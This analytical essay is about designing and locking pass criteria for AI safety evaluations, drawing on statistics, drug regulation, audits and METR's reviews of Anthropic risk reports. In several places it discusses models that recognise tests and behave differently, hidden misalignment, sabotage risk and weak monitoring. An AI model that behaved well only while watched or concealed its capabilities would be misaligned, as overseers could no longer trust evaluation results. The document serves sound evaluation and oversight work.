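Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks run ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations. If the agent would misbehave on 1% of all tasks, it passes with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%, instead of the 5% it would have with 300 independent trials.

Real agents vary between runs, so the loss is usually smaller. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group of related tasks and ρ is the correlation within a group. For 1,000 trials in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the test is equivalent to about 270 independent trials. The International Network recommends several trials per item to measure how much a model's answers vary. Extra runs on the same tasks are useful for this,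 but they reveal little about how the model behaves on other tasks.

The correlation may also come from the model. Kaur points out that a model may infer that it is being tested and adopt a single strategy for all the trials. Thousands of clean trials may then show little more than that strategy, and the correction for groups of tasks does not account for this.

### Retries

A developer that fails the test can try again without fixing the system, and each new attempt raises the chance of passing at least once. Suppose it submits five versions, all with a true rate of exactly 1%, to the 300-trial test. Each version fails with probability 0.951, and all five fail with probability 0.951⁵ = 0.778, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The chance is the same if one version takes the test five times with fresh tasks.

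Good systems need retries too if the test is weak. A system with a 0.2% failure rate has only a 55% chance of passing the 300-trial test on one attempt, but a 98% chance of passing at least once in five. Its developer can fairly object to a rule that allows only one attempt. The 1,000-trial test mostly removes that objection, because the same system passes on its first attempt 95% of the time.

Drug manufacturers have the same problem when a batch fails a laboratory test. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects to "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives a passing result and then disregarding the failures. The FDA wants manufacturers to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to results. Unless the laboratory can show that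 it made an error, it should report the failing result along with the passing ones, and it should not hide the failure in an average. If a drug must contain at least 90% of the stated dose and the tests give 89%, 90% and 91%, the average meets the specification, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure.

An AI evaluation contract could adopt the limit on attempts and the full reporting with little change. It could also make each attempt harder to pass, so that the overall risk of a false pass stays at 5%. If the 1,000-trial test allows three failures instead of four, a system with a 1% failure rate passes a single attempt about 1.0% of the time and at least one of five attempts just under 5% of the time. However, a system with a 0.2% failure rate then passes a given attempt 86% of the time instead of 95%. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the parties can allow a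 2.5% risk of a false pass on the first attempt and halve it for each later one, which keeps the total below 5% however many attempts there are.

The count of attempts has to include tests that the developer abandoned and tests by other evaluators. Otherwise a developer could withdraw after a bad start, or go to five evaluators and publish one report. Private rehearsals are less of a concern if the official test uses fresh tasks, because a version that was lucky in rehearsal has to be lucky again. (A later section covers private testing of many model variants on public leaderboards.)

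### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can get several chances to pass a single test if someone may decide during the test when to end it. Suppose the evaluator passes a system that has no failures in 299 trials, and otherwise continues testing and accepts one failure in 473 trials, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. Each of these rules, fixed in advance and used alone, limits the chance of a false pass to 5%. But a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of satisfying at least one of them.

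Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false pass. An ordinary p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the system were at the limit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks this value continuously is certain to get a false rejection eventually, which here means a false pass.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials. Stopping early is harmless only when the verdict can no longer change, for example after a fifth prohibited trial under the specimen clause. But stopping early can save a lot of money. *Physical AI* reports a sequential test for comparing robot control policies that needed up to 32% fewer trials with no loss of accuracy.

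Zhou and colleagues use a method that lets the evaluator stop at any time and works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is bad. In a simple version for the 1% limit, the evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each prohibited trial multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome for a system at 0.2% divided by its probability for a system at 1%. For a system at exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow, and for worse systems it tends to shrink. A system at 1% or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every trial and declare a pass at 20 without exceeding a 5% risk of a false pass.

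Statisticians call this kind of running score an e-process. The score for a system with no failures reaches 20 after 373 trials, compared with 299 trials under the fixed rule, and each failure adds about 200 trials. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that a method valid at every stopping time cannot have more power than the best test designed for one fixed sample size, and in practice has less.

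*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to AI evaluations, stopping once the estimate is precise enough. In Bayesian statistics, the conclusion depends only on the data and a prior, which expresses beliefs about the failure rate before the test, so the reason for stopping does not matter. This works well for describing a model's performance, but for a pass criterion someone has to choose the prior, and an optimistic one helps the developer. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayesian methods also don't always keep the rate of false passes below a stated cap when testers choose when to stop.

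### When a poor product is worth submitting

The 5% error rate used so far is a convention. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) show that the right rate depends on how much a pass is worth to the company being tested. In their model, the company knows its product's quality but the regulator doesn't. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million), so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it does.

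A pass can then be weak evidence that a drug works. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, companies submit them all, and the test passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones, then 56% of approved drugs are useless. Cutting the 5% error rate to 0.5% turns a company's expected gain on a useless drug back into an expected loss of $5 million.

A developer that knows its product is poor expects to lose money by trying if αR < C, where α is its chance of passing, R is the reward for passing and C is the cost of trying. The error rate α should therefore be below C/R.

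Suppose a test costs an AI developer $500,000, including delay, and a pass wins it a contract worth $20 million in profit. The highest safe error rate is then 2.5%, the cost of the test divided by the profit from the contract. A developer whose agent is at the 1% limit gains about $480,000 on average by attempting the 300-trial test. It still gains about $70,000 from the 1,000-trial test with four failures allowed, but loses about $300,000 if the test allows only three. If one attempt is profitable on average, so is another on the same terms, so the developer has a reason to keep trying until it reaches the limit on attempts.

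In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) extend the result to developers that choose when to stop testing. They show that a poor product is unprofitable under every stopping strategy exactly when the reward, divided by the entry cost, is an e-process like the running score above. The reward can also come in stages. With an entry cost of $500,000, a score of 20 could bring $5 million of business and a score of 40 another $10 million. A poor product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of the first reward and a 1 in 40 chance of the second, so on average it earns no more than the entry cost. Their model has no cost per trial, which is unrealistic for long agent tests.

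The theory assumes that the developer knows its product is poor. A developer that wrongly believes its agent is safe will apply anyway, so the public also needs a test with an error rate low enough to catch honest mistakes. The theory also assumes that a company cannot sell without passing. Frontier AI developers usually can, so R is only the extra business a pass brings. When R is small, bluffing is unprofitable, but developers of good systems also have little reason to pay for a strict test.

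## Who writes the criteria

A developer that writes the pass criterion can choose one it knows its agent will meet, then follow it exactly. The specimen clause prohibits four kinds of action, such as sending data outside the test network or disabling a monitor. Suppose the developer proposed that list knowing that its agent sometimes sends clients misleading emails. The evaluator could run all 1,000 trials correctly, apply the 1% limit strictly, and still pass the agent. More trials would not help, because misleading emails are not on the list.

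Few AI engagements have a pass mark at all, so the best-documented cases come from audits of privacy, online platforms and hiring software.

### Facebook's privacy programme

Under a 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC. EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, later used a freedom of information request to get redacted copies of the assessments.

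The order required privacy controls suited to Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data, but left the company to design them. Facebook's management then asserted in writing that the privacy programme existed and worked, and PwC examined that assertion. According to PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (released in 2018), which covers the two years to February 2017, management based its description of the programme on "Company-specific criteria". PwC's 2013 and 2015 reports use the same phrase. PwC did more than check controls against a list, because it had to explain why they suited the company. But it started from controls that Facebook had described, so it could easily overlook a danger that Facebook had not planned for.

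PwC concluded in 2017 that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that Facebook protected users' information. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of up to 87 million users. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, so it overlapped with the periods that two PwC assessments covered.

Facebook learned of the breach in late 2015, but MIT Technology Review pointed out that nobody outside knows whether it told PwC. If it did not, PwC might have missed the breach whoever wrote the criteria, so the case doesn't prove that the company's criteria caused the failure. It does show that a company's own controls can receive a clean opinion even when there has been a huge leak of the data they were meant to protect.

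PwC could not complete its next assessment, but said that it would have found the controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. An assessor can therefore reach a negative verdict under such an arrangement, although PwC did so only after the scandal was public and while the FTC was investigating.

The FTC then wrote more of the standard itself, in a later order that listed ten areas Facebook's privacy programme had to address. MLex reported that the first independent assessment under that order found gaps and weaknesses. The stricter order may have helped expose them, but by then any assessor also had good reason to look harder.

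### Vague duties in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Firms such as EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out the first round, and most of the reports came out in late 2024.

The auditors had to check some loosely worded duties. For example, a platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. For each duty, the auditor must conclude positive, positive with comments, or negative. Someone has to write a benchmark for words like "timely" before the auditor can reach a conclusion.

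Under the European Commission's 2024 rules for these audits, the platform first gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must then decide the audit criteria and can reject the platform's benchmarks. However, those benchmarks are already written, come with data, and fit the way the company works.

Suppose a platform's benchmark is to decide 90% of reports within 72 hours (invented figures). An auditor can check precisely whether the platform met it. But 72 hours is far too long to wait when a report concerns a credible threat of violence, and the slowest 10% may include the hardest and most serious cases. A positive conclusion would then correctly state that the platform met its benchmark but mislead readers about whether it fulfilled its duty.

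The first reports contained both positive and negative conclusions, so the auditors did not approve everything. But Brown observed that while they assessed procedures well, they had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved. It is much easier to write a benchmark for whether a platform carried out a risk assessment than for whether its recommendations harm teenagers.

Europe's arrangement still has two advantages over the Facebook assessments. The platforms must publish the audit reports, so outsiders can compare what different auditors accepted as "timely". The Commission can also investigate a platform regardless of what its auditor concluded.

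### A formula without a pass mark

New York City defined a much more exact measure. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of the group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

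Local Law 144 does not specify what ratio is acceptable. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.76, or 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The auditor and employer also have a lot of freedom in how they produce the number. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow some historical data, such as particular periods, to be left out if this is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with data reliability, the range of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. These problems are real, although both work for Eticas, a firm that sells broader bias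 audits, and so have an interest in finding the legal minimum too low.

An invented example shows how much the choice of data can matter. An employer uses one tool to fill two kinds of job:

| Jobs | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Administration | 105 of 300 (35%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.70 (women) |
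| Both together | 115 of 400 (28.8%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 0.96 (men) |

Women do worse than men in both kinds of job, but the combined figures look nearly equal because most women applied for the jobs that were easier to get. The city fixed the formula, but whoever decides whether to combine the jobs still determines whether the public sees the gap.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how the law worked in practice. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers have to give applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

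Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair. But while the city set how the ratios were calculated, employers decided whether the law covered their tools. An employer that got a bad ratio could decide that its tool was not covered and publish nothing, and the researchers suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

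### The pymetrics audit

The 0.8 figure comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

Candidates assessed by the hiring company pymetrics play short games that measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk, and a model compares their results with those of the client's successful employees. Before releasing a model to a client, pymetrics tests whether it meets the four-fifths rule for race and gender. Researchers at Northeastern University audited this process, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

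The researchers and pymetrics agreed on the audit's questions beforehand. The main ones were whether the code enforced the four-fifths rule, whether demographic data directly affected the predictions, and whether someone could bypass the checks by accident or on purpose. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the payment did not depend on the result. The researchers were free to publish whatever they found. They examined the source code and concluded that the software enforced the rule as pymetrics described.

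This design is better than that of the Facebook assessments in several ways. Pymetrics chose the criterion but did not invent it, and it could not redefine the 0.8 threshold if a model scored 0.76. Readers of the audit could look up the rule and see what the audit covered.

Critics objected that the scope was narrow. The researchers checked whether pymetrics kept its own promise about fairness, but did not test whether the games predicted job performance or examine how they treated disabled candidates. Given enough applicants, a tool that chose candidates at random would meet the four-fifths rule almost every time, but it would be no use to an employer. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which also invited suspicion.

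The criticism is fair, but it applies mostly to how people use the result. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics' software enforced a particular rule. A client or journalist is likely to remember it as showing that the hiring tool is fair, for which it is weak evidence.

### Reviewing claims that the developer wrote

In frontier AI, outside reviewers often judge a developer's argument about its own models. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026.

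The first dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made the company's case that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. METR sent written questions and interviewed staff, and its questions helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

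METR distinguished this review from an assessment in which it would build its own case for or against safety. It had to assume that Anthropic answered many questions in good faith, and it said that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

A reviewer can still reject the developer's argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might weaken the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was well aligned. METR relied on its own measurements of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests, as well as Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development.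 Anthropic had based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (August 2026), shows how much a developer decides when it writes the claims. The section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of harmful goals that its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds it does not know about. Claim 7 is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which means Anthropic is vouching for the completeness of its own list of dangers.

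Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, and rates each as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests.

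Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of the four arguments would cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five (an invented figure). If they are independent, the combined reduction is a factor of 625. If they all fail when a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, the four may be little better than one. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment, but the report has no agreed rule for how much a shared weakness should lower the rating.

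Anthropic also changed its overall rating without such a rule. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company raised the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations but added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously here, but a company under more pressure could use it to avoid raising a rating.

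Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

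They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader who knows only that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low doesn't know why it is low or whether it is likely to stay low. Low risk is more likely to last if the models are well aligned and closely monitored than if they are merely not yet capable enough to do great harm, because the next model could be. If the two parties had fixed "the risk is low" as the only criterion in advance, Anthropic would have passed. If they had instead fixed a criterion for each of the eight claims, stating what evidence would defeat it, Anthropic might have passed on capabilities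 and failed on detecting misalignment.

The developer can also write the warning thresholds. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research after its previous risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

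When METR writes the questions itself, it can ask every company the same ones. Its pilot assessed four companies for the danger of rogue deployments over the same month. METR still depended on the companies for information, but none could present only the claims it found easiest to defend.

### The possible authors

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares government institutes, contractors working with them, independent third parties and AI companies as developers of tests. It proposes nine considerations for choosing among them, including the expertise and model access required, cost, urgency, and whether the work involves classified information. Whoever develops a test makes many of the decisions that go into a pass criterion, such as which danger to measure and how to assess the results.

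The best argument for letting the developer write the criteria is that it knows the most about the model. It has seen the model fail in training, has records of incidents, and can run experiments that outsiders lack the access or money for. Thurnherr and colleagues consider company-written tests valuable and cost-effective when a test requires a lot of expertise and access. No outsider could have written Anthropic's eight claims in the same detail. But the developer gains from a favourable result, and it could use the same knowledge to write criteria that its model will pass.

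An evaluator has less to gain from any one model passing, and it can apply the same criterion to several developers and learn from each engagement. Several evaluators working independently can also try different methods and check each other's results. Their weak point is that they depend on repeat business from AI companies, as Thurnherr and colleagues also warn. An evaluator may also, in good faith, prefer criteria that suit the tests it already owns, and those criteria could leave out important harms.

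A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes criteria for a whole industry before anyone knows which products they will help or hurt. Competitors, customers and academics can all object to a draft, and a developer cannot easily drop the finished standard after a bad result. But a standard often takes years to write, and the methods for testing frontier models can go out of date in months. Large companies can also afford to send more people to committee meetings than charities or small customers can. Standards bodies may therefore do best with rules that change slowly, such as how to calculate error rates, count retries and report exclusions.

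Governments have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because they answer to voters, including people who never bought the product but would suffer from an accident. They can also make a criterion compulsory and use classified information, which matters for tests on biological or nuclear weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to play a bigger part where both companies and third parties have the wrong incentives. They cite Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies, or private auditors appointed by those bodies, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. But Stein and colleagues also found that too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

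Governments do not necessarily write good criteria either. The Digital Services Act sets ambitious duties, but auditors and platforms had to interpret the wording. New York specified an exact formula but set no pass mark and let employers judge whether the law applied to them.

Different parties can write different parts of the criterion. For the office agent in the specimen clause, the clients whose data is at risk could set the 1% limit, or a regulator could set it for them. The developer could be required to hand over its incident records, which the evaluator could use to write the list of prohibited actions and choose the tasks. If those records included complaints about misleading emails, the evaluator would add sending such emails to the list. The developer could comment on drafts, and its comments and the evaluator's replies could be published with the final text. If testing is voluntary,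 though, the developer can still refuse the revised list.

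## Fixing the criteria before testing begins

Suppose the developer accepts the evaluator's longer list of prohibited actions, and the agent then sends misleading emails in six of 1,000 trials, two more than the specimen clause allows. If the only copy of the criterion is a file that the two parties share, they can decide that two of the emails were just unclear, or quietly delete misleading emails from the list, and readers of the report would see a pass. To prevent this, the parties have to lock the criterion before testing, in a form that outsiders can check later.

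### Registration, deposit and hashing

The simplest way to fix a criterion before testing is for the parties to upload its full text to a public register that neither of them runs. The register dates and publishes the text, and keeps every later version next to the first. When the report comes out, anyone can compare it with the registered criterion. Medical researchers have used registers of this kind for over 20 years.

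Sometimes the parties can't publish everything, for example because an annex describes tasks that would help someone build a weapon. They can instead deposit the document with a third party, such as a law firm or a standards body, and instruct it to release the text on a set date or show it to named reviewers. The depositary can read the document and confirm that it is complete and that there is only one version. However, outsiders have to trust the depositary, which may have a reason to favor the developer if the developer is paying it.

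A cryptographic hash lets the parties commit to a confidential document without showing it to anyone. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The procedure has five steps:

1. The parties finish the document and add a long random string to the end.
2. They compute the hash of the file.
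3. They publish the hash, with the name of the engagement, somewhere that records the date and that neither of them controls.
4. The evaluator runs the test.
5. The parties release the document, including the random string. Anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, outsiders who knew the whole document except the threshold could compute the hash with 0.5%, 1% and 2% filled in and see which one matched. The check at the end works because nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Parties who worry that someone will find a way can also publish a hash of the same document from an unrelated function.

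A developer could publish three hashes, for criteria with thresholds of 1%, 2% and 5%, and later reveal only the criteria that suit the result. A register with readable entries mostly avoids this problem. To prevent it with hashes, both parties should announce a single hash for each named engagement and treat any further hash as an amendment. Publishing a hash also doesn't oblige anyone to reveal the document. If the agent fails and both sides stay silent, the public knows only that an engagement existed.

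| Lock | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | This text existed on this date, and these are the later changes | Whether anyone had already seen results |
| Deposit with a third party | The same, if the depositary is honest; also that there was one complete version | Whether the depositary is independent |
| Published hash | The revealed file is identical to the one hashed on this date | Whether there were other hashes, and whether the parties will ever reveal the file |

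None of the three shows that the criterion was fixed before testing began. A date proves that a document existed by then, but the evaluator might have finished half the trials the week before. One remedy is to make the test depend on something that did not exist when the parties locked the criterion. For example, they can agree to select the 1,000 tasks with a formula that uses the next national lottery draw. Nobody could then have run exactly those trials before the draw. The evaluator can also publish the date it first had access to the checkpoint.

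The developer may still have tested the agent privately and know its failure rate before it agrees to a threshold, and the lottery draw doesn't prevent this. If the developer must disclose its own test results before the parties set the threshold, the evaluator at least knows as much as the developer.

### Changing a locked criterion

Some changes are legitimate. The email server in the harness may turn out to be broken, or a reviewer may notice that the list of prohibited actions forbids something customers want. The parties therefore need to write rules for amendments into the document before they lock it.

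A workable rule for changing the criteria before the first counted trial is that either party can propose a change, both must sign it, and the new version goes on the register with a reason at least five working days before testing starts. The delay gives outsiders time to object. After the first counted trial, the threshold, scoring rule and decision rule should not change. If a fault makes the test impossible to run as written, someone who hasn't seen any results can decide how to fix it.

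The report should print the criterion's original wording next to the final wording, with the date of each change, who asked for it, and who had seen results by then. Where possible, it should also give the verdict under both versions. Suppose the agent takes a prohibited action in five trials, one more than the criterion allows, and the parties then agree that deleting a temporary file should not count, which leaves four. The report would record a fail under the original criterion and a pass under the amended one. Readers can then judge whether the amendment was reasonable.

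### Heart trials before and after registration

The best evidence on whether fixing criteria in advance matters comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). A trial's primary outcome is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, so it is roughly equivalent to a pass criterion. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

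Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare their primary outcome, whereas before they could measure many things and present the one that came out best. In 7 of the 30 earlier papers, the primary outcome was unclear. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

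This is still a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had led most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in placebo use (about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods), but they say they cannot show that registration caused the drop.

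Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it registered before *publication*, which doesn't show that it registered before it began. In their list, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the register, so many of those probably registered after they had begun. The researchers running them may not have seen any results by then, since large trials usually keep results from the investigators, but we can't confirm that from the register alone.

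I would guess that registration explains a good part of the drop, mainly because of the 12 trials with benefits elsewhere.

### Registered outcomes that nobody checked

A register is of little use if nobody compares it with the published results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or register entry from before the trial started. They followed CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing, and so accepted any change that the paper declared.

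Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 outcomes that the researchers had not specified in advance and did not declare as new, an average of more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but doing so had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* suggested that the people who run the registers should deal with inaccurate entries. One trial had three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

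These figures count departures from the plan. The team did not judge whether each departure changed a trial's conclusion, and many probably made no difference. But usually nobody had checked the paper against the register, though a reader who sees that a trial was registered is likely to assume that someone had.

An AI evaluation needs one authoritative version of the criterion and a named person, outside both parties, who checks the report against it before publication. The check should take less time than in medicine if the criterion is as specific as the specimen clause.

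### An agreement that also binds the regulator

Drug companies can get a firmer commitment than registration provides. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes how a company can ask the agency to agree in writing to a trial's design, size and planned analysis. The company must ask before the trial begins, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. The agreement covers only the critical parts of the design and doesn't guarantee that the drug will be approved.

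After testing begins, the agreement can change only if the company and the FDA both consent in writing, or if the director of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has emerged that is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. Such issues include new data that cast doubt on the agreed measure of success, new safety concerns, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the company's application. If the company departs from the agreed protocol in a way that matters, the FDA is no longer bound by the agreement.

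Before the FDA withdraws one of these agreements, the director must notify the company in writing, give reasons and offer a meeting, and may consult outside experts. If the director still decides to withdraw the agreement, the FDA sets out the evidence in a letter, and the company can have another meeting and then appeal. From 1997 to 2016, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and withdrew fewer than 1% of them.

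The best-known withdrawal concerned Vascepa, a fish-oil drug made by Amarin. The agreed measure of success was a reduction in triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA withdrew from the agreement in 2013 because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Amarin fought the decision for a long time before the two sides reached a settlement about how it could promote the drug, according to Premier Research, a company that runs clinical trials. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each withdrawal makes these agreements less valuable, particularly when a trial is complete or nearly complete.

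That complaint is understandable, but an agency that had to honour an agreement whatever it learned might approve drugs that don't help patients. The FDA's procedure deals with this fairly well, because the grounds for withdrawal are narrow and the agency has to explain its decision. An AI evaluator could include a similar clause. It would be in a weaker position than the FDA, though, because a developer that dislikes the decision can hire another evaluator.

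### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

The thresholds in developers' own safety policies are public and dated, which is one safeguard against later changes, but the developer can still amend them without anyone else's agreement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the policies of all twelve companies it compared provided for updates.

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record. Its first policy dates from September 2023, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions up to July 2026. The table shows the main changes to thresholds and to their consequences.

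| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaces tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability does not require those safeguards |
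| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model do not much affect the risk |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever competitors do | Acting alone may not make the world safer |
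| April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research | To match the original intent better |
| May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | To follow the actual threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research again | Unclear whether steady progress that depends on AI would count |

Some revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. But some changes were awkwardly timed. For example, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect.

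The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy was the largest. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

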